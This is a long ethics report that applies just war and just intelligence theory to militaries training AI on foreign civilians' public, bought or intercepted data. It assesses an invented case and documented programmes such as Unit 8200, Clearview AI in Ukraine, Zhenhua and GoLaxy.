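# Ethical limits on mass collection of foreign civilians' public data for military AI

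## What the question is and the principles used to answer it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can gather what people in another country have posted online, along with records that anyone can see or buy, and train AI systems on it. Most of this data is ordinary, such as holiday photos, arguments about football, job histories, and location data that a weather app sold to a broker. Very little of it concerns soldiers or secrets. The ethical question is whether a military may use an enemy population's public data this way and, if so, on what conditions.

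Intelligence agencies have long read what foreigners publish as a matter of routine. Henschke, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of National Security Intelligence Institutions*, note that open sources, from news media and government reports to social media, supply a large volume of the material agencies use. AI gives agencies a new reason to collect everything, because a model can train on nearly all the posts it is given, whereas an analyst wants only the few that matter.

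### Terms

Publicly available information is anything that anyone can lawfully see, request or buy, such as an open post or an entry in a public register. Some agencies also count commercially available information, which is data that brokers sell. The usual example is location records from phone apps, which are an awkward case because the phone's owner never published them.

Scraping is the automatic copying of large amounts of content from websites and platforms, for example by a program that visits every open profile on a social network and saves the photographs. Bulk collection means gathering data about many people without first selecting them as individuals, so most of the data concerns people of no intelligence interest. An agency that saves every public post from one city is collecting in bulk, unlike one that follows the account of a single known general.

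How an agency uses the data matters as much as how it collected them. This report distinguishes two uses, though a single post can serve both. General training use means training a model in a skill, such as understanding a regional dialect from millions of posts, without seeking facts about the people in the data. Person-identifying use means using the data or the model to recognise, profile or flag particular people, for example by matching a face in a street photograph to a name.

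### An invented case, and why it divides people

Suppose that country A is at war with country B. A scrapes the public posts and photos of B's 20 million adults and trains two systems on them. Model 1 is a language model, which is a general training use. Model 2 flags members of B's armed forces, which is a person-identifying use. The scrape is bulk collection because A picked out none of the 20 million beforehand and most of them are civilians. The example leaves open who started the war, who signed the order and how long A keeps the data, since a reviewer has to ask about these. The next section covers real programmes, which are less tidy. Each later section applies one test to A's programme.

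Many people's first reaction will be that A is doing something mild by the standards of war. The philosopher Seumas Miller, in *Truth-seeking and the principles of discrimination, necessity, proportionality and reciprocity* (2021), contrasts "knowing things" with "killing people and breaking things" and holds that intelligence work is inherently the less harmful of the two. A person whose posts helped to train Model 1 loses neither life nor liberty by it and will probably never find out. A model that can interpret B's dialects might warn A of an attack, and a system that can tell soldiers from civilians might spare some civilians. Cécile Fabre, a philosopher who has written a book on the ethics of espionage, goes further. *Probing the Limits of Ethical Espionage* summarises her view as being that a political community facing an unjust war of aggression is required to spy on the aggressor,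 so long as the spying is necessary, proportionate and effective. If A is the victim of this war, it could fail its own citizens by refusing to collect the data.

The argument is strong, but more so for Model 1 than for Model 2. Miller concedes that the consequences of intelligence may well be as harmful as force itself. Many steps separate Model 1, the dialect model, from anyone's death. Model 2 produces a list of people whom A's forces may go on to attack, so the difference between knowing and killing does much less to excuse it.

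The opposite reaction is that people who posted for their friends did not agree to supply data to an enemy army. A woman in B who shares pictures of her brother's wedding has agreed to let people look at them, but if the brother is a conscript, the pictures may help A find him. Skerker, in *The rights of foreign intelligence targets*, argues that service personnel arguably waive their claim against attack by future enemies when they enlist, while most bystanders whose information is caught up in collection have made no such waiver. Skerker does think that bystanders give up some claims in other ways, and so does not conclude that all such collection wrongs them. A's case is no stronger if B is a dictatorship with no privacy law. Miller holds that innocent citizens of an enemy authoritarian state have moral rights, including privacy, whatever their legal rights.

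One of these reactions compares the scraping in A's programme with bombing, and the other compares it with what the people concerned agreed to. Both comparisons can be accurate, so trading intuitions won't settle the disagreement. A reviewer needs principles for deciding how much weight to give each comparison.

### From just war to just intelligence

A similar question arises in just war theory, a centuries-old debate about how something normally wrong can be permissible, and within what limits. CIA's *Managing Covert Political Action* recounts that the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas required a proper authority, a just cause and a right intention for going to war, and that later writers added other conditions, including last resort. These conditions on the decision to fight are called *jus ad bellum*. A separate set, *jus in bello*, governs the fighting itself. Soldiers may deliberately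 attack combatants but not civilians, may use only as much violence as the military aim requires, and may not cause harm out of proportion to the gain. On the traditional view, the rules of fighting apply equally to both sides, so a soldier whose country is in the wrong can still fight justly.

Just intelligence theory is an attempt to set similar conditions for intelligence work. An early example is Angela Gendron's *Just War, Just Intelligence* (2005), which offers an ethical framework for foreign espionage. Skerker cites her among the sources of what some call the liberal dilemma, in which a state dedicated to human rights may have to infringe the rights of foreigners to protect those of its own citizens. *Just Intelligence, Just Surveillance, & the Least Intrusive Standard* (Auten, 2016) reports that Michael Quinlan, once the senior official at the British Ministry of Defence, coined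 *jus ad intelligentiam* for the decision to collect and *jus in intelligentia* for conduct while collecting. He did so in a 2005 lecture, which he turned into an article in 2007.

Quinlan was thinking mostly about secret methods. Political Theology's *Examining Just Intelligence Theory* describes a spectrum in Quinlan's article that runs from the trade negotiations of a fictional Ruritania, which are probably not worth spying on, to terrorist plans. Quinlan wanted states to weigh and perhaps try open methods before clandestine ones, and suggested prohibiting serious coercive violence, or near-equivalents such as blackmail, against people whom the state has no right to harm. Collecting public posts is an open method and involves no such coercion, so a theory made for informers and interrogations gives little reason to object to scraping any one post. If A's programme is wrong, it must be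 because of its scale or what A does with the results.

Ross Bellaby's 2014 framework is more helpful here. *Intelligence and the just war tradition* (Bellaby, 2021) restates its six principles: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, proportionality, last resort and discrimination. They rest on an account of harm as damage to a person's vital interests, which include physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty, self-worth and privacy. These interests come in degrees. The more intimate the information, the stronger the expectation of privacy, and the greater the threat an agency needs to justify taking it. Bellaby ranks collection methods on a "ladder of escalation" by the harm they do. On this account, scraping can harm people who are never arrested or shot at, though the harm may be small. Bellaby also drops Quinlan's split between deciding and conducting, at least for online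 collection, because intelligence work never stops and has no declared beginning. Every operation therefore has to satisfy all the principles.

David Omand, a veteran of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Mark Phythian likewise apply one merged list of principles to single operations in *Principled Spying* (2018). Their short version, in Zócalo Public Square's *Can Spies Be Ethical?*, names right intention, proportionality, right authority, reasonable prospect of success, discrimination and necessity. They include the prospect of success to stop "general fishing expeditions or mass surveillance", which seems to count directly against copying the posts of 20 million adults. But under discrimination they ask only that agencies assess and manage the intrusion into the lives of people who are not targets, which still allows a good deal of intrusion. Scherf (2026) writes in *Responsible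 Peacemakers* that the theory remains dominant in its field, but thinks it serves individual spies badly.

These principles can apply to public data if intelligence is defined by its purpose, as Miller defines it. On this definition, information becomes military intelligence when military agencies seek it in order to win wars or deter attackers. Henschke and colleagues also deny that secrecy is a necessary feature of intelligence. Fabre's book, *Spying Through a Glass Darkly*, instead defines espionage as seeking information that its subjects would probably rather keep secret, which hardly fits an open post. Miller's definition suits this question better because it follows what A is doing. The wedding pictures become military intelligence when A scrapes them for Model 2. Fabre's definition may also cover what Model 2 yields, since B's people may well want to hide it even if every picture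 that went into it was public.

### The seven conditions

The later sections use seven principles from Miller (2021). *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* lists them beside the just war principles on which they are modelled. Under either list, A acts justly towards B only if A meets all seven.

| | A may wage war on B only if | A may collect intelligence on B only if |
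|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | A is defending itself against B's military aggression | A aims to make it possible to remove a threat that B poses to its national security |
| 2. No other use | A uses lethal force only to end that aggression | A collects only for the ultimate purpose of removing that threat |
| 3. Authority | A's forces fight under a legitimate political authority | A's agencies collect under a legitimate political authority |
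| 4. Last resort | A has no other means of defence | A has no other means of making the removal possible |
| 5. Prospect of success | A has a reasonable chance of winning | A has a reasonable chance of making the removal possible |
| 6. Consequences | War will probably turn out better, all things considered, than no war | Collecting will probably turn out better, all things considered, than not collecting |
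| 7. Conduct | A deliberately attacks only legitimate targets, uses only the violence it needs, and does no disproportionate harm | A deliberately collects only on legitimate targets, collects only as much as it needs, and does no disproportionate harm |

Conditions 1 to 6 make up the *jus ad intelligentiam* and condition 7 the *jus in intelligentia*. Condition 7 contains the principles of discrimination, necessity and proportionality, which much of the later analysis relies on. Discrimination allows a state to deliberately harm or collect intelligence on morally legitimate targets only. Necessity requires the state to choose the least harmful means that works. In Miller's example, an officer who can learn what is needed from a suspect's phone metadata (who called whom, and when) should not hide cameras in the suspect's home. Proportionality requires that the harm done not outweigh the good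 achieved.

Miller presents these conditions in order to criticise them, and thinks the fourth is probably false, an objection that belongs with the question of authority and purpose. The conditions are still a useful checklist, as long as failing one is not treated as automatically decisive. Writers also classify them differently. Scherf lists necessity among the conditions for engaging in espionage at all, while Miller lists it under conduct.

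Two of Miller's additions matter for bulk data. The first is reciprocity, which has no counterpart among the seven. It means judging a state's conduct towards foreigners partly by what other states do, or may then do, to its own people. If state A scrapes data on state B's adults, A has a weaker complaint when B does the same to A's. The second is a distinction between the macro level, at which an agency sets up and runs a whole database or model, and the micro level of a single operation that uses it. Quinlan's split follows the course of a war, in which a government first decides and soldiers then fight. Decisions about a database continue after it is set up, because officers may draw on it for years, for purposes that nobody had in mind at the start.

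In the invented case, the scrape and the training of both models belong to the macro level, and each officer's decision to act on a flag from Model 2 belongs to the micro level. A justification at one level does not settle the question at the other. A might have excellent reasons to build Model 2 and still wrong a man in B by treating him as a soldier because of a poor match. Nor can an officer who carefully checks every flag make up for a database that A should never have built. Applying any of the seven conditions, though, requires knowing what data A has taken and which models it has trained, and those are questions of fact.

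## Establishing what a programme takes and what it trains

Before judging A's programme, a reviewer needs to know where the data came from, how many people it covers, how many of them have no military role, what the models learn and who will use them. The phrase "trained on public data" doesn't provide any of this information. In several of the real programmes that outsiders have managed to study, some or all of the data was not public, and a model that learned a general skill was also meant to help look people up.

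### The facts to get first

A military can get data on foreigners in five main ways: copying open material, buying records from brokers, intercepting messages, breaking into computers, and seizing phones and files. Only open and bought data can count as publicly available, even on the widest definition that agencies use. Collectors mix these sources, so a reviewer has to check where each part of a dataset came from. Balding and Potter, in *Chinese Open Source Data Collection, Big Data, And Private Enterprise Work*, examined a Chinese company's database on foreigners and estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of it was not easily available from public sources. They suspected that some of that share was hacked but could not be certain. An army that buys data has to ask its supplier where the records came from, since a file on open sale may contain stolen ones.

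The number of people whose data a programme takes is hard to establish because companies and agencies tend to count records. A's figure of 20 million covers only the adults whose accounts A copied. Their photos also show children, as well as guests from other countries who never posted anything in B, and a single wedding album can add a hundred faces.

The share of people in the data with no military role depends on how A chose them. If A had followed only accounts that mention a regiment, the share might be small. Because A took everyone, the share will be close to that among B's adults generally. If B had 400,000 people in uniform, they would be 2 per cent of its adults, and the other 98 per cent would be civilians. Reservists and arms factory workers complicate the count, so the reviewer should ask for separate figures on them.

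Looking at what a user can get out of a model helps show what it has learned. If an officer can enter a name or upload a face and receive an answer about that person, the use is person-identifying, whatever the developers intended. The user's role also matters, because a translator at headquarters who reads a captured order with the help of Model 1 does something quite different from a patrol commander who wants a list of men to detain.

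States seldom publish what data their programmes collect or what they train with it. Outsiders depend on leaks, journalists' sources, procurement notices and sales material, all of which have weaknesses. Surveillance firms have a motive to exaggerate what they can do, and agencies have a motive to keep quiet. In the cases below, a claim counts as established if the operator has acknowledged it or if outsiders have checked it in the records themselves. Any other claim counts only as reported, however plausible.

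### From collection to use

Developers usually follow the same steps, which one Chinese patent application describes in unusual detail. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, which belongs to the state-owned arms manufacturer NORINCO, filed it in October 2024. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), an analysis for the security company Recorded Future, summarises the proposal. The academy's engineers would collect five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals, reports from human informants and open sources such as social media. They would clean and organise this material, for instance by using social media connections to map links between people, and build nine datasets from it. Military specialists would check and supplement a further set of example instructions. The engineers would then fine-tune ChatGLM, an open-source, general-purpose Chinese language model, by training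 it further on specialised material. A separate store would supply the model with recent intelligence while officers used it.

A patent only describes a design, and Haver does not vouch for the engineers' technical claims. But the steps follow the usual order in machine learning, and that order fits A's programme well enough to show which steps involve B's civilians.

Nearly all of them come in at collection, when A copies the accounts of pensioners and paratroopers alike.

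Filtering comes next, but it doesn't remove the civilians from Model 1's data. Developers of a language model filter out duplicates, spam and text in the wrong language, and they keep the arguments about football because those contain the dialect. For Model 2, A might filter by military or political interest. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the Beijing data company GoLaxy reported doing something similar when it sifted 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and picked out about 3,000 key actors. GoLaxy had to process the accounts of the other 177,000, more than 98 per cent of the total, to rule them out. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone deleted their data.

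Labelling affects Model 2 more than Model 1. A system that flags soldiers usually needs some examples labelled as soldiers and others labelled as civilians, so A's staff look through private people's photos to teach the system what civilians look like. Labelling also introduces errors. If a labeller mistakes an actor in costume or a man in a surplus army jacket for a soldier, the system may flag others like him.

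During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Model 1 is trained to predict the next word, and any one person's posts change it very little. Once A has trained it, A can run it without the posts. A face recognition system, by contrast, compares each new face with stored photos of known people, called reference images. If Model 2 works this way, the photos of B's civilians remain in use for as long as the system runs, and any of them can be returned as a match.

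The programme takes in data from more civilians when the models are used. An officer might photograph everyone at a checkpoint and run the pictures through Model 2, including pictures of people who may never have had an account. Model 1 raises the same problem if A gives it intercepted messages to summarise. It would then help A to pick out individuals, even though A trained it only on language.

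Some military training data comes from the battlefield rather than being scraped from people's accounts. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that a military dataset available to NATO and Ukrainian users has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. A reviewer would still ask who else the drones filmed.

### Intercepted calls as training data

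The best-documented attempt to teach a military language model how a population talks used intercepted conversations, not public data. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance agency, was training a model on millions of conversations between Palestinians, using calls and texts it had obtained through surveillance of the occupied territories. Unlike B's citizens, these Palestinians lived under the rule of the army that was monitoring them.

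The evidence that the project exists is strong. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites three Israeli security sources who confirmed it, and a 2024 public lecture at a conference in Tel Aviv in which the intelligence officer Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff claimed to have led the work. Sayedoff said the team had sought "the largest dataset possible" and wanted everything the state had ever held in Arabic. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees worked on the project during reserve duty.

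The evidence for the scale is thinner. One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, only some of which came from Palestinians under military rule. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, reports that the data also covered Lebanese dialects. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had used it.

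The army has neither confirmed nor denied the details. It told the investigators that professionals lead a rigorous process whenever it uses technological tools, to make intelligence as accurate as possible. It told the Jerusalem Post that it uses various methods to detect and suppress terrorist activity, and that it could not give details of how it processes information.

The unit used private calls because, according to Sayedoff, existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects. One source said that transcripts of everyday conversation hardly exist online, at least not in the quantity such a model needs. An agency that tries to teach a model a dialect from open material may therefore run short and turn to interception. If A says that Model 1 trains only on public posts, the reviewer should ask whether those posts were enough.

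The same source made clear that the developers deliberately included uninvolved civilians because their conversations were useful for training. A call in which someone asks a friend to come outside because they are waiting by the school has no intelligence value, but for training, the source said, "it's gold".

The unit seems to have wanted the model to do more than learn a dialect, which is a general training use. The sources said a key benefit would be the model's ability to go through large amounts of surveillance material and answer questions about specific individuals. Goshen gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal material from people not suspected of a crime in order to train a tool that could later help create suspicion.

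That worry draws on the sources' accounts of smaller language models already in use, which transcribe and translate calls and search them for signs of anger or hostile intent. Officers can then choose suspects without knowing Arabic. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month", one source said. The investigators reasonably infer from this that the larger model would lead to more arrests, but they did not observe such an increase. Six months later, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's access to its technology over the storage of intercepted calls on its cloud (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, 2025).

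### Faces scraped from Russian social media

Clearview AI, a New York company, comes much closer to A's Model 2. Its software copies photographs of faces from the public web, and a customer who uploads a picture gets back matching images with links to the pages they came from. In early March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered the service to Ukraine for free. The database already held more than two billion images from Russian social media sites such as VKontakte. Clearview had done the scraping before the war and had been selling access to American police forces, so Ukraine did not have to scrape anything itself. A reviewer who asked only what Ukraine's own agencies had collected would have missed Clearview's database.

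Ukraine's government has acknowledged the use that drew most attention, which was finding the social media accounts of dead Russian soldiers and tracing their families to tell them of the deaths. Mykhailo Fedorov, a vice prime minister, described it in a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2022). The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022) describes one search, in which Ukraine's national police had photos of a dead man without identifying patches. A facial recognition app returned a similar-looking 33-year-old from Ulyanovsk, who wore a paratrooper's uniform in his profile pictures. Officials tried to reach his relatives in Russia and got no response, so nobody outside the police confirmed the match.

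Telling a family that their son has died can be a kindness, but in a Telegram post Fedorov also presented the notifications as a way to break the myth of a "special operation" in which nobody dies. The interior ministry set up a public, searchable website of dead Russians, which listed more than 71,000 people by November 2023, according to Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*. The intended audience was the relatives, who had no military role.

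Use spread quickly. After less than a month, more than 200 accounts at five agencies had run over 5,000 searches. Twenty months into the war, Bergengruen counted more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies and at least 350,000 searches. By then Ukrainian officials were using the tool for the following purposes, among others:

- to check for infiltrators at checkpoints and identify people who had lost their papers
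- to identify members of a pro-Russian militia in Crimea, more than 70 of whom prosecutors were able to name
- to find 198 abducted Ukrainian children, partly from family photos on Russian social media
- to pursue drug dealers and business owners who had kept trading with Russia

The search for the children is probably the strongest case for this kind of collection, and it depended on photos of private families. Several of these uses have little to do with Russian soldiers, and some targeted Ukraine's own citizens.

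The figures come from people with an interest in showing that the tool works. Officials said it had helped them identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, and the company advertises 99.85 per cent accuracy. Neither figure measures how many matches were correct in the field, on photos of damaged faces. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat, who used a similar Russian service, thought people were more often right than wrong but could easily misidentify someone without a second clue such as a tattoo.

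Clearview AI's product is still changing. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. In Britain, after years of litigation, the company and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, still disagree about what the system does. The company is contesting a fine from the regulator, and Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports its argument that the technology does not monitor behaviour.

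### Chinese collection on foreign populations

Leaked material has shown outsiders some of the work of two Chinese companies that gather data on foreigners. The older case is Zhenhua Data, a firm in Shenzhen that claimed on its website to hold records on 2.4 million people and 2.1 billion social media posts. A source connected to the company passed its Overseas Key Information Database to Christopher Balding, an American academic who had taught in Shenzhen. Balding and Robert Potter, of the Australian security firm Internet 2.0, published their analysis in September 2020. The company's programs appeared to have copied profiles, photos, posts and likes from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. Most entries had a score, though Balding and Potter could not work out the formula.

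Internet 2.0 recovered the records of about 250,000 people, roughly a tenth of the number claimed. VOA's *China Data Leak Points to Massive Global Collection Effort* reports that they included 52,000 Americans and 35,000 Australians. Most people seem to have been included because of their positions or work in politics, business, science or the armed forces. Zhenhua's staff evidently chose people or types of people, so much of this was not bulk collection in the strict sense. The records also covered relatives of the people chosen, including the 11-year-old daughter of Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister.

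Zhenhua's representative told the Guardian that there was no database of 2 million people, and denied any link to China's government or military. That denial is hard to reconcile with the company's website and marketing, which named the military as a customer. Balding and Potter saw no direct evidence that any Chinese agency had used the data in an operation, and they describe a searchable database rather than training material for a model.

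GoLaxy, the company that sifted the Hong Kong accounts, makes more use of AI. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of its internal documents, which the New York Times reported on in August 2025. The documents describe a system that profiles people from their social media and then generates messages for artificial accounts to post. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the documents and found that GoLaxy's Taiwan database held detailed files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records, a number about equal to Taiwan's population, according to The Online Citizen. These records came from closed databases. A reviewer who assumed that GoLaxy only monitored social media would have missed its largest set of personal records.

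Another GoLaxy project aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles on Taiwan and sort the people in them into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective ones. The resulting list of named people came from open sources but was ready for use in divisive campaigns.

GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state are in dispute. One document lists among its clients a unit of China's People's Liberation Army that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. The company says it has no affiliation with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), Benson and Goldstein write only that GoLaxy "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and military institutions. Their caution is sensible because some of the documents are sales pitches. There is some evidence of actual operations. Doublethink Lab is confident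 that GoLaxy ran four social media accounts, partly because two of them had GoLaxy engineers among their followers or friends.

Accounts of the same documents differ even on simple numbers. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that at least 117 US lawmakers had profiles. The Online Citizen reports that the company tracked all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had more than 500 members. One of the two outlets probably misread a phrase. Anyone relying on this case should check the original documents, which Vanderbilt has put online.

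Benson and Goldstein also examined a leak from Geedge Networks, which makes censorship and monitoring equipment. The company's researchers explored how language models could combine intercepted data, including location histories and social ties, to predict what people might do. Their work looks similar to Unit 8200's, except that it mainly concerned people inside China. Geedge has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but the leaked files do not show China receiving data from those countries. The researchers ran short of computing power in 2024 and used simpler methods instead, according to the files.

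The Chinese military's plans are visible mainly in its procurement requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for AI-related products and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some are for large-scale web crawling to forecast social unrest and political tension. One is for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets for influence. Another is for a library of open-source video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, from which a system could put one person's face on another person's body. A civilian's holiday video in such a library would be raw material for forgeries, which is a different use from collecting facts about that person or training a model in their language.

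An army's requests show what it wants but don't establish that it received it. Most of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Outsiders cannot easily check them because the notices are no longer online and the three researchers withheld references to individual documents.

Haver also reports that researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for military open-source intelligence. A Chinese contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a model for the same work, built on software from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though Haver warns that sellers have reason to overstate such claims. One academy patent proposes fine-tuning a model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. That is a fairly harmless use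 of public text, so it would be a mistake to treat every Chinese military model like GoLaxy's.

### Location data that the US military bought

The clearest case of bought data comes from the United States. Cox (2020), in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, used public records, interviews with developers and technical analysis to trace two routes by which location records passed from phone apps to the US military. In one, US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a Babel Street product. In the other, the data went through a broker, X-Mode. The source apps included a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Axios' *U.S. military buys app tracking data from private services* (2020) also mentions a Muslim dating service and weather apps.

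The command did not deny the purchase. The Business Standard's *US military buys location data of popular Muslim apps* quotes the command's statement that the software supports "Special Operations Forces mission requirements overseas". The purchase and its foreign purpose are therefore established, but the number of people whose data it covered is not, because download counts include people who deleted the app or never shared their location. Cox's investigation concerned access to location data and did not show that anyone used the records to train a model.

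This kind of data is the hardest to call public. A stranger could find out where a prayer app's user was last Tuesday only by paying a broker or asking someone who had. If A adds such records to its scraped data, its reviewers should list them separately, even if A's own rules class both as publicly available information.

Language models make it easier to get answers out of such records. +972 Magazine reports that the CIA has built a ChatGPT-like tool to analyse open-source information, and that British agencies are developing their own models. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. The same tool could be used on foreigners, and those whose records a broker has sold have less say over its use than Americans do.

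### The cases side by side

The evidence is usually strongest on where the data came from and weakest on what the military did with it.

| Case | Source of the data | Scale | Use | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200's language model | Intercepted calls and texts, not public | 100 billion words, according to one source | Learning spoken Arabic, in order to answer questions about individuals | Strong that the project existed, from a public lecture and three sources; deployment unknown |
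| Clearview AI in Ukraine | Open web, scraped by a private firm | 40 billion images by 2023 | Identifying the dead, soldiers, suspects and abducted children | Strong on use, which officials confirm; accuracy and totals rest on interested parties |
| Zhenhua | Mostly open, 10 to 20 per cent not | 2.4 million people claimed, about 250,000 recovered | Profiles and scores of influential foreigners | Strong that the database existed, though the firm denies it; no direct proof of military use |
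| GoLaxy | Social media and news, plus closed household records | About 23 million records on Taiwan | Profiling people and targeting messages | Fairly strong on plans and data, from leaked papers; limited on operations; state ties denied |
| Chinese military tenders and patents | Mostly open sources for the tools described here; one patent adds interception and informants | More than 9,000 AI-related tenders | Forecasting, influence and analysis | Strong on what the military wants; weak on what it has received |
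| US Special Operations Command | Bought location records from phone apps | Unknown; one app had 98 million downloads | Support for missions overseas | Strong on the purchase, which the command acknowledged; no evidence of model training |

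## Who may authorise the collection and for what purpose

US Special Operations Command said it bought location data from phone apps for "mission requirements overseas". A reviewer can learn from that phrase who wanted the data and roughly where they would use it, but not what threat it was meant to address. The phrase could describe almost any purchase the command might make. Stating a specific purpose is even harder for an army that trains a model, because its engineers may finish the model years before anyone knows how officers will use it.

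Four conditions deal with who may order such a programme and why: just cause, last resort, prospect of success and legitimate authority. They are hard to apply to ordinary intelligence work and harder to apply to training military AI.

### Stating a cause before there is a threat

Just cause for intelligence depends on a threat to national security, and few people agree on what national security includes. Miller notes that the US National Intelligence Strategy counts promoting American prosperity among its purposes. Read that loosely, national security becomes national interest, which could justify almost anything, since a state may have an interest in annexing its neighbour or enslaving people to make itself richer. Miller therefore limits the term to serious threats to the state itself or to one of its fundamental political, military or criminal justice institutions.

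Even this definition is much wider than self-defence, because a war begins and ends, whereas an agency can nearly always find a threat to national security somewhere. In a separate chapter, Miller considers replacing the general definition with a list of concrete purposes, such as helping forces in combat or finding out what a hostile state intends, but someone would still have to justify each one. Self-defence is too narrow a standard and national interest too broad, and Miller concedes that nobody has yet produced a workable theory in between.

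Henschke and colleagues loosen the condition further. They allow an agency to collect data to protect against a threat from B, or to give its own side a competitive national security advantage over B. The second purpose could justify a great deal of collection, since almost any data about B's population offers some advantage. But they exclude economic gain. In their example, one country bugs the room where a hostile neighbour's leaders are planning military action, and another bugs a meeting about resource extraction. Only the first country has the right intention, even if the second country's officials sincerely believe they are serving their nation.

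An open-ended purpose is especially troublesome for AI. Suppose A's defence ministry says it is collecting data to gain a "data advantage" over B. No amount of data would be enough, because B could always gather more, and no event would end the programme. A reviewer could not reject any dataset as irrelevant. Now suppose the ministry says it wants to translate captured orders written in B's eastern dialects. Its engineers would need text in those dialects, but not faces or location records. They could test how good the translations were, and the reviewer would see at once that this purpose doesn't cover Model 2.

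Defenders of open-ended purposes can fairly reply that agencies, as Omand stresses, spend years building capabilities that they can then direct at targets nobody foresaw. If A waited for a named threat before teaching a model B's dialects, it would start too late. This justifies describing Model 1 by the skill it is meant to learn, without naming a particular plot or attack, but it does not justify leaving the later uses undescribed. A could approve building the model for a stated skill and require a further approval, naming a threat, before officers apply it to anything else.

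Publishing the definition would also help. *Intelligence ethics not an oxymoron*, from the British security research centre CREST, lists under just cause the principle that governments should explain terms such as "national security" in published documents. British law already restricts the agencies to national security, serious crime and economic well-being, and economic well-being counts only where the threat comes from abroad and concerns national security. A parliament can hold an agency to a definition like this, but that is much harder if the stated purpose is an advantage.

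### First resort, not last

Miller objects to making intelligence collection a last resort because a government has to know whether an attack is coming before it can choose between war, sanctions and diplomacy. An agency that had to wait until everything else had failed could not find out whether anything had failed. Bellaby, whom Henschke and colleagues quote, calls this a paradox because agencies supply the information that establishes a just cause, so they cannot have established one before they start.

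Writers have proposed two replacements for last resort. In *Principled Spying*, Omand and Phythian drop it and rely on necessity, because states do not "go to intelligence" the way they go to war. The questions are then how widely an agency may collect and whether it could get the same result at less ethical risk. Henschke and colleagues prefer "logical resort", under which a state may do more as it becomes more aware of a potential threat.

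The principle of logical resort, which orders methods by how much the threat justifies, gives an uncertain answer on bulk scraping. Copying one person's public posts is among the mildest things an agency can do, which suggests that it may do so early. But copying everyone's posts is among the broadest forms of collection, and the agency would be doing it when it knew least. Henschke and colleagues do not explain how to compare a slight intrusion on millions of people with a deep intrusion on one.

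Miller's account of necessity makes it easy to collect too much. Writing in a co-edited collection, Miller observes that an agency may cultivate several informers when one would do, since the others make the information more reliable. Potential usefulness may be enough to justify gathering information, though it could never justify shooting a large group of enemy soldiers. This standard is sensible for a handful of informers, but it removes the limit on collecting training data, because one more post is nearly always potentially useful to a model.

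A reviewer can still ask what A tried first. Its engineers might start with an existing open model, broadcasts, books, or recordings made by paid volunteers. These may fall short, as newspaper Arabic did for Unit 8200, but A's officials should be able to show a test in which the alternatives failed. The size of the shortfall would give some idea of how much more data A needed.

### Whether it will work

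Miller's most interesting objection is that no one can know beforehand what an intelligence inquiry will find. An intelligence unit wants to find out whether a terrorist group can build a radiological "dirty" bomb, and it persuades a disaffected member to look into it. He discovers that the group has no such capability and no plans to develop one, but his questions arouse suspicion and the group murders him. Had the unit left him alone, he would be alive and there would still be no bomb, but the unit could not have known that without investigating.

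Miller concludes that any moral assessment of an intelligence operation beforehand is "necessarily radically incomplete". The assessor cannot weigh the value of an answer nobody has yet. It is therefore unfair to judge the unit by the informant's death alone, and even a thorough approval form cannot guarantee that an operation was worth the harm it caused.

Unlike with an informant, engineers can find out fairly easily in advance whether a model will learn a dialect, by training a small version and testing it on text it has not seen. They cannot find out what officers will discover with it or who will suffer as a result. A's officials might therefore be able to show that the model is very likely to work technically while knowing almost nothing about whether it has a reasonable chance of making it possible to remove a threat, which is what the condition requires. The model does not remove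 a threat itself. Someone has to act on its output, and may act badly or not at all.

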